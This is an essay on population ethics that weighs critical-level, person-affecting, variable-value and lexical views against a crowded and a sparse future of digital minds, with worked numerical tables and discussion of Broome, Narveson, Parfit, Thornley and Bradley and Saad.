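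In *Should We Value Population?* (2005), Broome points out that when economists estimate the benefits of safer roads, they count the people saved but ignore the descendants those people will have. Almost nobody objects, and Broome's explanation is that most of us care about making people's lives go well but do not see extra people as a benefit in themselves. If this intuition were right, an ordinary decent life would be close to neutral, and a bar at zero would be too low. But Broome rejects the intuition in its full form, so it gives only loose support to any particular bar.

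It is even less clear where the bar should be for minds unlike ours. Blackorby and colleagues discuss only humans but say that their principles can extend to other sentient beings. Suppose the bar is +5 for everyone, and that no mouse can have a life better than +2. Then adding any mouse, however happy, makes the world worse. If mice have a lower bar, two lives with the same welfare can count differently, which is hard to reconcile with impartiality. *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels* (Cato and Ishida, 2022) examines how the view should handle a mixture of species.

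Digital minds make this harder because engineers could choose what kind of mind to build. If simpler minds had a lower bar, a company could make the creation of its workers count as a gain instead of a loss by giving them simpler minds, without making any of them better off. Length of life also matters because the bar applies to the welfare of a whole life. A copy that runs for one afternoon and then shuts down would almost certainly fall below it, however pleasant the afternoon was.

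### The sadistic conclusion

If lives between zero and c make an outcome worse, adding enough of them can be worse than adding a few miserable lives. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called this the sadistic conclusion. Suppose c is 5 and a government must choose which of two groups of digital minds to create.

| Group added | Contribution of each life | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion minds at +1 | 1 − 5 = −4 | −4 trillion |
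| 100 billion minds at −20 | −20 − 5 = −25 | −2.5 trillion |

Under the formula, adding the 100 billion miserable minds is better than adding the trillion whose lives are worth living. The crowded future scores even lower, at −40 trillion, which is below the −37.5 trillion for a future with 1.5 trillion minds at −20.

Blackorby and colleagues accept the implication and offer two replies. First, if both populations are the same size, the one with positive welfare always ranks higher, so misery in itself never improves a population's ranking. The ranking reverses only when the population with positive welfare is much larger. Second, the view already implies that each extra life below the bar is bad, so they see nothing strange in the claim that enough of these lives outweigh another bad thing.

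This is consistent, but it mostly restates what the critic finds hard to believe. If a trillion beings are all glad to be alive, the critic doubts that their lives are bad at all, let alone worse than 100 billion lives of misery.

They also reply that, in practice, nobody following the rule would choose the miserable population if any available option has average welfare above the bar, because the best option would then be above it too. In the example, the government could do better than both options by adding nobody. This reply works for a planner who can choose the sparse future or no digital minds. It works less well if Hanson is right about competition, because governments might be unable to stop the population from growing and might have to choose among options that all fall below the bar. The rule could then rank a smaller, more miserable population above a larger one whose members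 are glad to exist.

Blackorby and colleagues also describe a modified rule that avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions. If average welfare is above c, the modified rule uses the critical-level formula. If the average is between zero and c, the value is the average divided by c, minus one. If the average is zero or below, the value is total welfare minus one. At c = 5, the crowded future, with average welfare of 1, is worth 1/5 − 1 = −0.8. Any population with negative average welfare is worth less than −1, so it always ranks below the crowded future.

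The modified rule has odd results of its own. For populations whose average is between zero and c, only the average counts, so ten trillion minds at +1 are as good as one. The parent's choice also depends on Euclid's life again. With the bar at 2, it is better for her to help her first child if Euclid's life was at +10, and better to have the second child if it was at −14. Blackorby and colleagues prefer the original rule, because they care more about keeping Euclid out of the calculation than about avoiding the sadistic conclusion. They also prove that no principle of this general kind can have all the properties they want.

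### Lives just above the bar

A positive critical level c blocks the repugnant conclusion as Parfit stated it, but a similar conclusion applies to lives slightly better than c. If c = 5, a life at +5.1 contributes 0.1. The sparse future is worth 4.75 trillion, so any population of more than 47.5 trillion minds at +5.1 would be better than the sparse future.

This is easier to accept than the original, because lives at +5.1 are some way above neutral. How much easier depends on how high the bar is, and Broome thinks the level is vague. Peter Vallentyne, reviewing *Weighing Lives*, judged that Broome's version avoids the extreme forms of the repugnant conclusion but perhaps not every form.

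Thornley (2022) argues in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* that raising the bar has a drawback. Losing a gumdrop's worth of pleasure and gaining a hangnail's worth of pain can move a life from just above the bar to just below it. Yet on this view, enough lives just above the bar are better than any population of wonderful lives, while enough lives just below it are worse than any population of awful lives. With the critical level c at 5, for example, 53 trillion minds at +4.9 would be worse than 50 billion minds at −100.

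The claim about wonderful lives is hard to believe if the bar is near zero, and the claim about awful lives is hard to believe if the bar is high, because the lives just below it are then quite good. Thornley concludes that one of the two will be implausible wherever the bar is. A single bar also implies that one life just above it is better than any number of lives just below it, even if the lives are all long and eventful and differ only by a hangnail.

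### A range instead of a single bar

A natural response is that there is no sharp line, and that adding a life is neutral over a range of welfare levels. Broome argues that "neutral" can't then mean "equally good", because at most one level can be neutral in that sense. Suppose that adding a person at +3 leaves the world as good as before, and so does adding her at +7. Then the two enlarged worlds are equally good. But the second is better for her and no worse for anyone else, so it is better.

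Wlodek Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, defends the idea by denying that the two worlds have to be comparable. If a new life falls within the range, the world with it is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as the world without it, a relation philosophers call incommensurability or incomparability. The resulting critical-range view applies the same formula as before at every level of c in the range, and one outcome is at least as good as another only if its value is at least as high at every level.

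Suppose the range runs from 0 to 10. Because the formula is a straight line in c, checking the two ends is enough.

| Outcome | Value at c = 0 | Value at c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded future | +10 trillion | −90 trillion |
| Sparse future | +5 trillion | +4.5 trillion |
| No digital minds | 0 | 0 |

The sparse future is better than having no digital minds, since its value is positive at both c = 0 and c = 10. The crowded future is ahead of both alternatives at c = 0 and behind both at c = 10, so it is neither better nor worse than either. It is not equally as good as the sparse future, because a small improvement to one of two equally good outcomes would make it the better one. If every mind in the crowded future were at +2 instead of +1, the two futures would still be incomparable.

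Bossert, Cato and Kamaga show in *The structure of critical sets* that, under plausible conditions, the neutral levels must form an unbroken interval. Rabinowicz thinks the pressure to put the bottom of that interval exactly at zero is "quite strong". If it were higher, some lives would be good for those who live them but bad for the world, which he finds rather implausible. Starting the interval at zero also removes the sadistic conclusion. A trillion minds at +1 are no longer worse than 100 billion at −20, but they are not better either, because they rank higher at c = 0 and lower at c = 10.

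Broome objects that this incomparability needs an explanation. In the usual examples of incomparable options, different values conflict, as when Sartre's student had to choose between his country and his family. Adding a happy person involves no such conflict, so Broome calls the appeal to incomparability "a fudge". On the account Rabinowicz favours, value depends on what it is fitting to prefer, and two outcomes are on a par if people may permissibly prefer either one. He could then say that the range reflects our freedom to care about extra happy people or not, which requires no conflict of values.

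### What incomparability costs a decision-maker

Broome's most serious objection is that neutral additions are "greedy", meaning that they can cancel out real losses. Suppose, for this case only, that creating the ten trillion minds at +1 also lowers the welfare of each of eight billion living humans by 50 points, a total loss of 0.4 trillion. Most people would expect a terrible loss plus a neutral addition to be bad overall. But compared with having no digital minds and no loss, the outcome's value is 9.6 trillion higher at c = 0 and 90.4 trillion lower at c = 10, so it does not count as worse.

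Thornley says that both Rabinowicz and Johan Gustafsson, who applies a neutral range to moments as well as whole lives, accept greediness. He sharpens the objection by considering lives with some happiness and no suffering. If the minds in the crowded future live like that, they are still within the range, and at c = 10 their total is −90 trillion, far below the −5.5 trillion for 50 billion minds at −100. So on the critical-range view, ten trillion mildly happy lives are not better than 50 billion dreadful ones.

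This matters for policy because almost every large decision affects who will exist. Broome worried in a lecture, according to the Harvard Center for Ethics, that greedy neutrality could swallow up our assessments of any policy that changes the population. A government asking whether to allow mass copying would get the answer "neither better nor worse" across a huge range of possible harms and benefits.

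A decision-making system that can't rank its options would still have to act. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, considers having it do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or treat the options as equally good. He thinks none of these is ideal. Doing nothing is a poor choice here, since the population may grow by default.

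A planner who treats incomparable options as equally good can also end up with a worse plan than she started with. Suppose that, before any digital minds exist, she plans the sparse future. She switches to the crowded future because it is not worse, and later to a future with 50 billion minds at +90 because that is not worse than the crowded one. Her final plan is clearly worse than the sparse future. She could avoid this by refusing any plan that is worse than one she has already given up, but then what she should do depends on which plans she considered earlier.

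### Thornley's alternative

Thornley traces incomparability to the difficulty of weighing happiness against suffering within a life. He holds that there is no precise exchange rate between the two. One outcome is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on every reasonable exchange rate. His view does not subtract a critical level from each life's welfare.

In his main illustration, happiness gets a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 and suffering gets the rest. A drab life has 2 units of happiness and no suffering, while a turbulent life has 20 units of happiness and 18 of suffering. At equal weights, both lives have a value of +1. Across the range of weights, the drab life's value ranges from +0.8 to +1.2, so adding it always improves the outcome. The turbulent life's value ranges from −2.8 to +4.8, so adding it makes the outcome neither better nor worse.

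Thornley's view therefore avoids the sadistic conclusion, and happy lives that contain no suffering can't cancel out anyone's losses. How the crowded future compares with the sparse one depends on what the lives contain. If the ten trillion minds have turbulent lives, the two futures are incomparable. If they have drab, painless lives of muzak and potatoes, and the minds in the sparse future have 200 units of happiness each and no suffering, the crowded future has twice the value at every weight, so it is better. Thornley's view thus implies the repugnant conclusion when the lives are drab and painless.

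## Person-affecting views: creating happy minds is not in itself a gain

The total view and the critical-level views disagree about how good a life must be before adding it improves the world. People who hold a person-affecting view reject the question because they think an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and that a mind that never exists has missed out on nothing. On their view, creating fifty billion or ten trillion happy digital minds is no gain over creating none.

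The best-known defence of this idea is the philosopher Jan Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967). Much later, Narveson said his main point had been that utilitarianism does not commit anyone to making happy people, "but only to making people happy".

### Whose interests count

Versions of the view differ over who the "someone" can be. Presentists count only people who exist at the time of the choice. If no digital minds exist yet, a presentist has no reason to prefer either future, because the humans alive today fare equally well in both.

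Once one of the futures arrives, a presentist who was indifferent beforehand will favor keeping it. If the sparse future comes first, its 50 billion minds become present people, and each would lose 99 points in a move to the crowded future. The newcomers' lives would not count as a gain. If the crowded future comes first, moving to the sparse one means shutting down 9.95 trillion minds. If each loses nearly a point, they lose almost 10 trillion points in total, about twice what the survivors gain.

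Necessitarians avoid this by counting only people who will exist whatever we choose. If the two futures contain entirely different digital minds, only the humans count, and the two futures are equally good. If the 50 billion minds of the sparse future would also exist in the crowded one, they count too, and the sparse future is better by 4.95 trillion. But a necessitarian ignores the other 9.95 trillion minds, who will be as real as anyone if planners choose the crowded future. Taken strictly, the view gives planners no reason to care whether those minds are content or in agony.

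Defenders of wide person-affecting views hold that creating someone can benefit her, although nobody suffers a loss if she never exists. On these views, a mind created at +1 receives a benefit of 1, so adding up the benefits gives the same sums as the total view. Parfit discussed such wide principles, and they don't help a critic of the crowded future. The replies to Hanson come from the narrower versions.

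Hughes gave one of these replies while defending limits on how many copies uploads may make, writing that "potential future people, uploads or human, do not have rights; only existing people do". This does not fully answer Hanson, who claimed in their published debate that creating uploads would be good, not that potential uploads have a right to exist. Many things are good although nobody has a right to them. Hughes needs a further argument that creating a happy upload is not good, and Narveson offers one.

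### Nobody is happier for having been born

Narveson answers an old objection to utilitarianism, that it would oblige us to have as many children as possible so long as their happiness exceeded their misery. He replies that Bentham and Mill wanted everyone to be as happy as possible, which means that if a person exists, he should be as happy as possible. This doesn't imply anything about how many people there should be. On his reading of utilitarianism, a moral reason to act must also come from a change in some particular person's happiness.

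Narveson illustrates this with an imaginary country called Fervia. The king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians will rise because a city of extremely happy Martians is about to join the country. The average will go up, but no Fervian will be any happier, and Narveson thinks the Fervians would be right to feel cheated. When the king made his promise, "Fervians" meant the existing population, but when he claimed to have kept it, the word also included the Martians.

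Having a happy child can raise average happiness in the same way. Suppose nine people each have a happiness of 1, and a tenth is born with a happiness of 2. The average rises from 1 to 1.1, but none of the nine has gained anything. Narveson argues that the child has not gained either, because he had no earlier level of happiness that being born could have raised.

The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart wrote that he preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy beings, but did not know how to argue with someone who felt otherwise. Narveson says this is because the preference is a matter of taste. In his view, moral reasons arise once there are people to help or harm, and nobody has a duty to create more occasions for duty, just as the duty to keep our promises does not require us to make as many as we can.

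A defender of vast digital populations, such as Hanson, can accept that a digital mind may not be better off than if it had never existed. Its life may still be good for it, as Parfit thought, and Hanson can say that this is enough to make creating it worthwhile. Narveson's conclusion follows only if moral reasons depend on someone becoming better off, which Hanson would deny.

### The Asymmetry

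The argument also seems to lead to an implausible conclusion. If nobody can gain by being born, then nobody can lose by it, and creating a mind that suffers all its life should be as neutral as creating a happy one. Narveson accepts that we cannot make someone miserable merely by giving birth to him, but he still thinks we have a duty not to have a child who we know will be miserable.

His explanation is that people can comply with a duty even if there is nobody to whom they owe it. They comply with the duty to relieve suffering wherever it occurs if they relieve the sufferer or if there is no sufferer. They break it only when somebody exists who suffers and whom they could have spared. A couple who have a miserable child break this duty, but if they decline to have a happy child, there is nobody they have failed to make happy.

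The Asymmetry, a label Jeff McMahan introduced in 1981, is the pair of judgments that there is reason not to create a miserable life but no comparable reason to create a happy one. Timothy Sprigge objected that if the miserable child has grounds for complaint, the happy child has grounds for gratitude, and it is unclear why only the complaint should matter.

Johann Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, thinks the puzzle comes from treating well-being as something to promote, so that more of it is always better. On his account, our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. The wide-scope form is a reason to ensure that, if we create someone, her life goes well. We satisfy it by creating a happy person or by creating nobody, and fail only by creating someone whose life goes badly. Frick sees the same structure in promising, where we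 have reason to ensure that if we promise something, we do it.

The proposal has met heavy criticism. Krister Bykvist and Tim Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, call it more plausible than earlier accounts and find that it rests on the wide-scope principle and two rules for inferring one reason from another. Jonas Aaron (2022) argues that the proposed analogies, including promising, do not match the Asymmetry. He also denies that acting for people's sake rules out reasons to create happy people. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Frick conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons concerned with states of affairs and reasons concerned with the people in them.

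The last two criticisms matter most for digital minds. Someone could value a mind for its own sake, not as a container for welfare, and still be glad for it that it exists. Hanson's gratitude for his own creation is roughly this attitude. The promising analogy is also only as strong as the intuition behind it. Few people think the world lacks anything because it contains too few kept promises, but many think it would lack something if it contained nobody.

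### What the Asymmetry implies for the two futures

Suppose competition leads to 2% of digital minds being treated so badly that their lives have a welfare of −20. In the crowded future, that is 200 billion minds with a combined welfare of −4 trillion. The table compares the total view with the strict form of the Asymmetry, on which miserable lives count against an outcome and happy ones add nothing.

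| | Total view | Strict Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded future, nobody miserable | +10 trillion | 0 |
| Crowded future, 2% at −20 | +5.8 trillion | −4 trillion |
| Sparse future, nobody miserable | +5 trillion | 0 |
| Sparse future, 2% at −20 | +4.88 trillion | −0.02 trillion |
| No digital minds | 0 | 0 |

On the total view, the crowded future is still better even with 200 billion miserable minds. On the strict Asymmetry, it is much worse, because the 9.8 trillion contented minds do not offset the misery. On this view, if misery is equally common in both futures, the crowded one is 200 times as bad because it has 200 times as many minds, though a future with no digital minds would be better than either.

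The effects on existing people also carry far more weight than they do on the total view. Suppose, for this paragraph only, that the crowded future makes each of the eight billion humans alive today one point worse off. That loss of 8 billion points is tiny next to the extra 5 trillion that the total view awards to the crowded future. On a person-affecting view, the loss is enough to make the crowded future worse, provided that no digital mind is miserable and none exists in both futures. If the crowded future made humans one point better off instead, perhaps because cheap labour raised the value of what they own, the same view would favour it.

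Narveson allows for such indirect effects. The only case he can think of in which people might have a duty to have children is when the existing population would suffer if it did not grow. He also expects critics to object that his theory would permit people to increase a slave population for everyone else's benefit. He believes this is false but says he has no space to discuss it.

### The non-identity problem

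A subsistence worker with a life at +1 might complain that its creators should have limited copying, since minds in a less crowded world would have had lives at +100. The creators can reply that this worker would almost certainly not have existed under a limit, because only one in 200 of the minds would have been created. The worker's life is worth living, so the creators have not made it worse off than it would otherwise have been.

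Gregory Kavka points out in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* that even slight differences in the conditions in which we have children can change which people exist. Parfit imagined a society that uses up its natural resources to live a little better now, so that later generations have a much lower quality of life. The policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so after a while it also changes who exists. The people who live in the depleted world would never have been born under a more careful policy. If an act is wrong only when it is worse for someone, the depletion seems to wrong nobody in those later generations. Philosophers call the difficulty of answering this argument the non-identity problem.

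The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* asks whether the usually large good of existing outweighs an unavoidable, usually limited flaw in that existence. It also asks whether morality requires more of us than making things better for people. For the minds in the crowded future, the good of existing is very small, which weakens the creators' reply, but the reply stands as long as that good is above zero.

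The non-identity problem may have less force for software than for children. A couple who wait a year to conceive will have a different child, but a company could often run the same stored mind on better terms, such as more leisure or a share of its earnings. A worker that would have existed either way can complain that the company treated it worse than it could have. The defence that the worker would not otherwise have existed works only if better terms would have made the worker unprofitable, so that nobody would have run it. In Hanson's competitive market, where pay falls to running costs, a single employer may be able to say this truthfully.

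### Kavka's slave child

Kavka's best-known example tests the same defence with a human being. As the 2010 blog post *The Ethics of Procreation* retells it, a couple want a $50,000 yacht, so they sign a contract, which they know is irrevocable, to have a child and hand him over as a slave to an evil man. The master turns out to be reasonably enlightened. The child grows up with a life worth living, would insist on this if asked, and does not wish he had never been born.

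Without the contract, this child would not exist. His parents have therefore not made him worse off, but most people still think they did something terrible. If most people are right, an act can be wrong even though the person it most affects is glad it happened.

Creating a subsistence digital worker is closely parallel to the slavery example. In both cases someone creates a person for money, on terms they would never accept for themselves, and the person has a life slightly or moderately worth living. But slavery is part of what makes the example so disturbing. A digital worker who can quit, keep what it earns and go to court lacks the slave's main grievance, even if it is very poor. The parallel is much closer for AI workers owned by the company that runs them.

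The example also shows that a complaint of this kind is little help in deciding which future is better. The child objects to his parents' conduct and to his master's power over him, but he does not wish his parents had stayed childless. Someone could agree that the creators of the crowded future wronged all ten trillion of its inhabitants and still think it good that they exist. The totals in the tables do not include wrongs, so anyone who thinks wrongs make an outcome worse has to subtract them separately.

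### Can creating a worker wrong it?

One way to explain the slave child's complaint is that exploitation need not make anyone worse off. A factory owner who offers desperate people a dangerous job at very low pay may leave them better off and still take unfair advantage of them. If so, someone can be exploited even if they would otherwise never have existed.

Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad (2025) develop this thought for digital minds in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. They imagine Emma, an em whom a company assembles from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company trains her until she reliably shares human goals, often by deceiving her and erasing her memory, and then sells her labour on a large scale. Bradley and Saad describe ten ways the company plausibly wrongs her, including by creating her at all.

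They do not object to having children, and they list features of Emma's case that ordinary parenthood lacks. The company makes her for what she can do, not for her own sake. It can foresee that training will harm her and that the harm will not be mainly for her benefit. Human parents can say that raising a child is an important part of a worthwhile life, but a company cannot, because it has no welfare of its own. The company also cannot easily appeal to liberty to defend creating her, since it plans to restrict her freedom to reproduce.

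Making Emma work is a separate wrong, because she is unpaid and never freely agreed to the job. Engineers could make her delighted to file tax returns without pay, but the company would still control her completely, and her delight would come partly from her training.

Bradley and Saad give three replies to the defence that Emma's life is good for her overall and that the realistic alternative was not to create her. First, companies are unlikely in practice to give minds like Emma enough pleasure to make up for the harms, just as most buyers choose cheap meat over meat from animals that lived well. Second, benefits do not generally erase wrongs. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's remark that he could not justify punching a colleague by pointing out that he had once helped her get a large pay rise. Third, a good life for a later version of Emma does not compensate the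 earlier versions that the company damaged and deleted, because the benefit goes to someone else.

These replies are strongest where the company could have created Emma without harming her, just as the colleague would have had her pay rise without the punch. If painful training is the only way to produce a working Emma, the analogy weakens, and the company's critics have to say that it was wrong to create her.

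Emma's case is also worse than that of the typical mind in the crowded future, which need not suffer, be deceived or lose its memory. That mind could still complain of low pay and a lack of alternatives. Bradley and Saad think paying Emma the market rate would be better than paying her nothing, but that the arrangement would still be unfair unless she could also look for other work, give informed consent and spend the money. A digital worker with those freedoms might still earn only its running costs. It would be hard to say that its employer exploited it, though one could still blame whoever let the market become so crowded.

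Another defence is that a mind designed to want its work has no grounds for complaint. Bradley and Saad discuss two thought experiments. Steve Petersen imagines a machine, the Person-o-matic, that makes people to order, and he argues that it is permissible to use it to create people who want above all to serve us. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza describe Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that joyfully plunges into the Sun to collect data because its makers gave it that ambition.

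Bradley and Saad reply that Emma does not start out with such desires. The company has to instil them through long and often harmful training, so her later approval cannot justify the training. They also doubt the two thought experiments, because a mind that happily sacrifices itself for something trivial may lack self-respect, and its makers may wrong it by giving it no chance to examine and change its values.

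Hanson's contract lawyer is in a different position. She decided to be copied before the copy existed, and the copy remembers agreeing. No engineer had to produce that consent, so the problem of consent that comes too late mostly disappears. But the lawyer keeps her job and her spouse, so she was not agreeing to live the copy's life. If she expected to be the lucky one, her copy may remember the bargain without thinking it fair. It is a further question whether minds that competition has selected for liking their work have good lives.

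Companies may also argue that if they treat their workers well, a less scrupulous rival will take over the market. Bradley and Saad point out that companies that use this excuse help create the situation they describe, because each one adds to the pressure on the others. The excuse is better for one small employer than for a market leader, and it does not excuse a government that could set the same rules for everyone.

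### Extinction and circular rankings

Narveson accepts that a universe with people in it is not morally better than one without any. He calls the preference for a populated universe non-moral, like Smart's preference for a larger one. Most person-affecting views condemn a disaster that kills everyone alive today, because the victims lose the rest of their lives, but not a painless end to reproduction if everyone now living is content with it.

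The Asymmetry makes this harder to accept. The philosopher Nils Holtug imagines the last inhabitants of the Earth, who will be equally happy whether or not they have descendants. They could bring billions of happy people into existence, but a few of those people would surely be miserable. If the miserable lives count against having descendants and the happy ones don't count in favor, the last inhabitants ought to let humanity end. By the same reasoning, we ought not to create the sparse future if even one of its 50 billion minds would have a life below zero.

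The other standard objection is that person-affecting comparisons form a cycle, as they did with the middle outcome in the mere addition argument. Some defenders respond by giving up on a single ranking of outcomes and saying only which options are permissible given the available alternatives.

Christopher Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* (2012) gives a precise version of this view. A person is harmed in an outcome if she exists there and would have had higher welfare in another available outcome, and the harm is the size of the difference. Not existing counts as zero welfare, but nobody is harmed in an outcome where she does not exist. The permissible options are those with the least total harm. Meacham deals with the non-identity problem by pairing up as many people as possible across outcomes and treating each pair as if they were one person.

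In a choice between the two futures and no digital minds, only the crowded future is wrong on this view. Each of the 50 billion minds in the sparse future has a counterpart in the crowded one who is 99 points worse off, for a total harm of 4.95 trillion points. The sparse future and the empty one contain no harm, so both are permissible.

If the sparse future is not available, however, creating the crowded future is permissible, because its inhabitants would otherwise not exist and so are not harmed. A company deciding whether to run one more worker at +1 usually faces this kind of choice, so it does nothing wrong, leaving aside any effect on other workers' pay. Ten trillion permissible decisions can then add up to a future that a government would have been wrong to choose. This gives companies a motive to make better terms impossible before they create anybody. It also fits poorly with the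 original idea that a bad outcome must be bad for someone, because many workers would be "harmed" only in that a different mind would have been happier.

Meacham's rule does not solve the problem of miserable lives. If 2% of the crowded minds are at −20, their harms total 4 trillion compared with not existing, and the happiness of the others does not reduce that total. Of the two options, only creating nobody is then permissible.

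Teruji Thomas's *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* describes softer versions of the Asymmetry that avoid this. In these versions, happy lives can make up for miserable ones but add nothing beyond that. The 9.8 trillion minds at +1 then more than cancel the −4 trillion, so the crowded future is no worse than having no digital minds. It would be worse only if more than one mind in 21, or about 4.8%, were at −20. The drawback is that one person's contentment compensates for another's misery. Bradley and Saad rejected this kind of trade when the company's later, happier Emmas were supposed to make up for the earlier ones.

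In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Theron Pummer distinguishes reasons that require us to act from reasons that only permit us to. On his view, the suffering in a future life gives us a requiring reason not to create it, while the happiness in that life can make creating it permissible but never required. Pummer argues that this view preserves the Asymmetry, solves the non-identity problem and does not condemn ordinary procreation. It would allow a society to create a mostly happy population of digital minds despite some suffering, or to create none. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, also offers a single explanation for both puzzles.

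## Views that put quality first, and why every view has a cost

Some critics of the crowded future agree that creating happy minds makes the world better, but think that lives at +1 are a poor substitute for lives at +100. They need a theory that gives quality more weight than the total view does. The simplest such theory is the average view, which scores the sparse future at 100 and the crowded future at 1, no matter how many more minds at +1 are added.

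The average view also implies that a universe containing only one mind, at +101, would be better than the whole sparse future. It can even favour adding miserable lives over adding good ones. Suppose the sparse future already exists, and a government must add either a trillion minds at +1 or 100 billion minds at −20. Adding the trillion minds would lower the average to 5.7, while adding the miserable minds would lower it only to 20, because there are fewer of them. So on the average view, the government should add the miserable minds. This is called the sadistic conclusion, and critical-level views also face it.

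### Letting extra lives count for less

Variable-value views are a compromise between the average view and the total view. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed one, which Spears and Budolfson (2019), in *Why Variable-Population Social Orderings Cannot Escape the Repugnant Conclusion*, write as

V = f(n) × average welfare

where n is the number of individuals and f(n) rises as n rises. On the total view f(n) is just n. To avoid the repugnant conclusion, f(n) has to grow more and more slowly and never pass some limit K. One formula that behaves this way is f(n) = nK / (n + K). The verdict on the two futures then depends on K.

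| K | Crowded future | Sparse future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 4.8 trillion |
| 9.9 trillion | 5.0 trillion | 5.0 trillion |
| 100 trillion | 9.1 trillion | 5.0 trillion |

There is no obvious way to choose K. Dean Spears and Orri Stefánsson looked for constraints on it in *What Calibrating Variable-Value Population Ethics Suggests*. They assumed that adding good lives improves the world in at least one very undemanding case. Given plausible estimates of how many people ever live and how well their lives go, this assumption made two leading variable-value views nearly the same as the total view. A critic who wants a variable-value view to favour the sparse future may therefore have to deny that adding good lives improves the world even in the undemanding case.

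Variable-value views handle suffering badly. With K at one trillion, a trillion minds at −20 have a value of −10 trillion, and a thousand trillion such minds have a value of about −20 trillion. A thousand times as many victims therefore make things only twice as bad. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, thought this indefensible. Like Huemer, he did not think that letting only the value of good lives diminish would solve the problem.

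These views also imply the sadistic conclusion. With the same K, adding ten trillion minds at +1 to the sparse future lowers its value to 1.4 trillion, while adding 100 billion minds at −20 lowers it only to 2.6 trillion.

### Parfit's lexical view

Parfit kept the idea that every life worth living makes the world better, and that its value does not shrink as numbers grow. He added that it is better for many people to have a high quality of life than for any number of people to have lives that are worth living but much less good in certain ways. Philosophers call this a lexical ranking, after the way a dictionary orders words, where no later letter can make up for a difference in the first.

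On this view, the sparse future is better than the crowded one, however many minds it contains, if the minds at +100 have the best things in life and the minds at +1 do not. Parfit's list of those things includes art, science, deep love and friendship, bringing up children well and being morally good. If the minds at +1 have them too, and their welfare is low for some other reason, it is unclear which future is better on this view.

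The view looks contradictory at first, because if each extra life adds the same amount of value, the total must eventually pass any fixed value. Parfit replies that this follows only if we represent value by numbers, which he thinks we shouldn't do. Some outcomes can be better than others even if there is no scale on which every outcome has a position.

### The objection from small steps

Suppose someone offers to replace the 50 billion minds at +100 with many more minds at +99. It seems a large enough gain in numbers could make up for the loss of one point per mind. If so, some larger population at +99 is better than the sparse future, some still larger population at +98 is better than that, and after 99 steps a vast population at +1 is better than all of them. To reject this conclusion, a defender of the sparse future apparently has to name a step, say from +57 to +56, at which no number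 of extra minds could make up for the loss of one point per mind.

Arrhenius (2021), in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, considers losses as slight as a minor pain or a life shortened by a minute or two. He assumes that a finite number of slight losses lead from an excellent life to one barely worth living, and he thinks this is hard to deny. He states the assumption separately because ever-smaller losses could continue forever without reaching that level. Broome is more sceptical of this kind of reasoning. He says Parfit's version, which tries to derive the repugnant conclusion from a modest premise about small losses, commits what he calls the "continuum fallacy".

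Parfit extended the argument with a series of human beings who stop developing at slightly younger ages, from adulthood down to infancy. If numbers can always make up for a slight loss in quality, some vast number of never-developing babies would be better than many people living the best adult lives. Applied to a single life, the same reasoning implies that it would be better for each of us to live for an enormously long time with only a baby's pleasures than to live one of the best adult lives. Parfit thought we should reject that conclusion. Engineers could build a similar series by making each model of digital worker slightly simpler than the one before.

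Parfit's way out is to deny that neighbouring populations in the series are better or worse than each other. Being a fairly successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor might be no worse than being a slightly more successful writer. But being a fairly successful writer is worse than being a slightly more successful one. Parfit calls the writer's life and the doctor's "imprecisely equally good". If the same is true of each population and the next, the sparse future can still be better than the population at the end, even though no single step makes things worse.

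This removes the need to identify one step where the series goes wrong, but a society could still reach the bottom of the series step by step, as a planner can on the critical-range view. Parfit compared the series to acts that each have tiny effects but together overheat the atmosphere. Hanson's labour market has the same structure, since each new copy lowers pay only a little.

### A harder case for Parfit

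A gentler version of Huemer's argument starts from an outcome with 50 billion minds at +101 and a million times as many at +95. Parfit agrees that this would be better than the sparse future, because the first 50 billion gain and the others have excellent lives too. If everyone were instead at +99, the first group would lose two points each, and a million times as many minds would gain four points each. If that is an improvement, the larger population at +99 is better than the sparse future, and the same steps can be repeated to reach still larger populations with lower welfare.

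Parfit has to say that the second change is not an improvement and that the two outcomes are only imprecisely equally good. He admits that this isn't plausible in itself, but he accepts it because he finds the repugnant conclusion even harder to believe.

Parfit's position is easier to hold when the best lives become much worse. In one of his cases, N people at welfare level +200 and a million times as many at +1 all move to +2. Total welfare and equality both increase, but Parfit still thinks the outcome is worse, because everything at the top of the scale is lost. He leaves open whether we ought to prevent the move. Someone might think we should make it for the sake of the many who would gain, even though the world would be worse.

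Parfit had earlier argued that populations of different sizes are imprecisely comparable just because their sizes differ, but he dropped the idea after reading Arrhenius's criticism. He instead adopted Arrhenius's suggestion that imprecision is more likely when different values conflict. Arrhenius doubts that this version helps in the case of +101 and +95. The best things in life may get slightly worse for the first group but better for a million times as many others, so quality itself seems to favour the change. Or everyone may have the same good things before and after, with only the pains spread more evenly.

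The second, deeper point is that a life can contain the best things and still be barely worth living. Arrhenius describes a life that is splendid for sixty years but ends with twenty years of horrible suffering, so that it is barely worth living overall. A crowded future of such lives would lose none of the best things in life. *Perfectionism and the Repugnant Conclusion* likewise concludes that concern for the best things cannot avoid the repugnant conclusion by itself, and would need help from another claim, such as that bad things count for more than good ones.

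Parfit mentioned these "roller-coaster" lives and set them aside. Arrhenius replies that Parfit can't reject only the drab version of the conclusion, because if enough roller-coaster lives would be better than the sparse future, then the same number of drab lives with slightly higher welfare would be better still.

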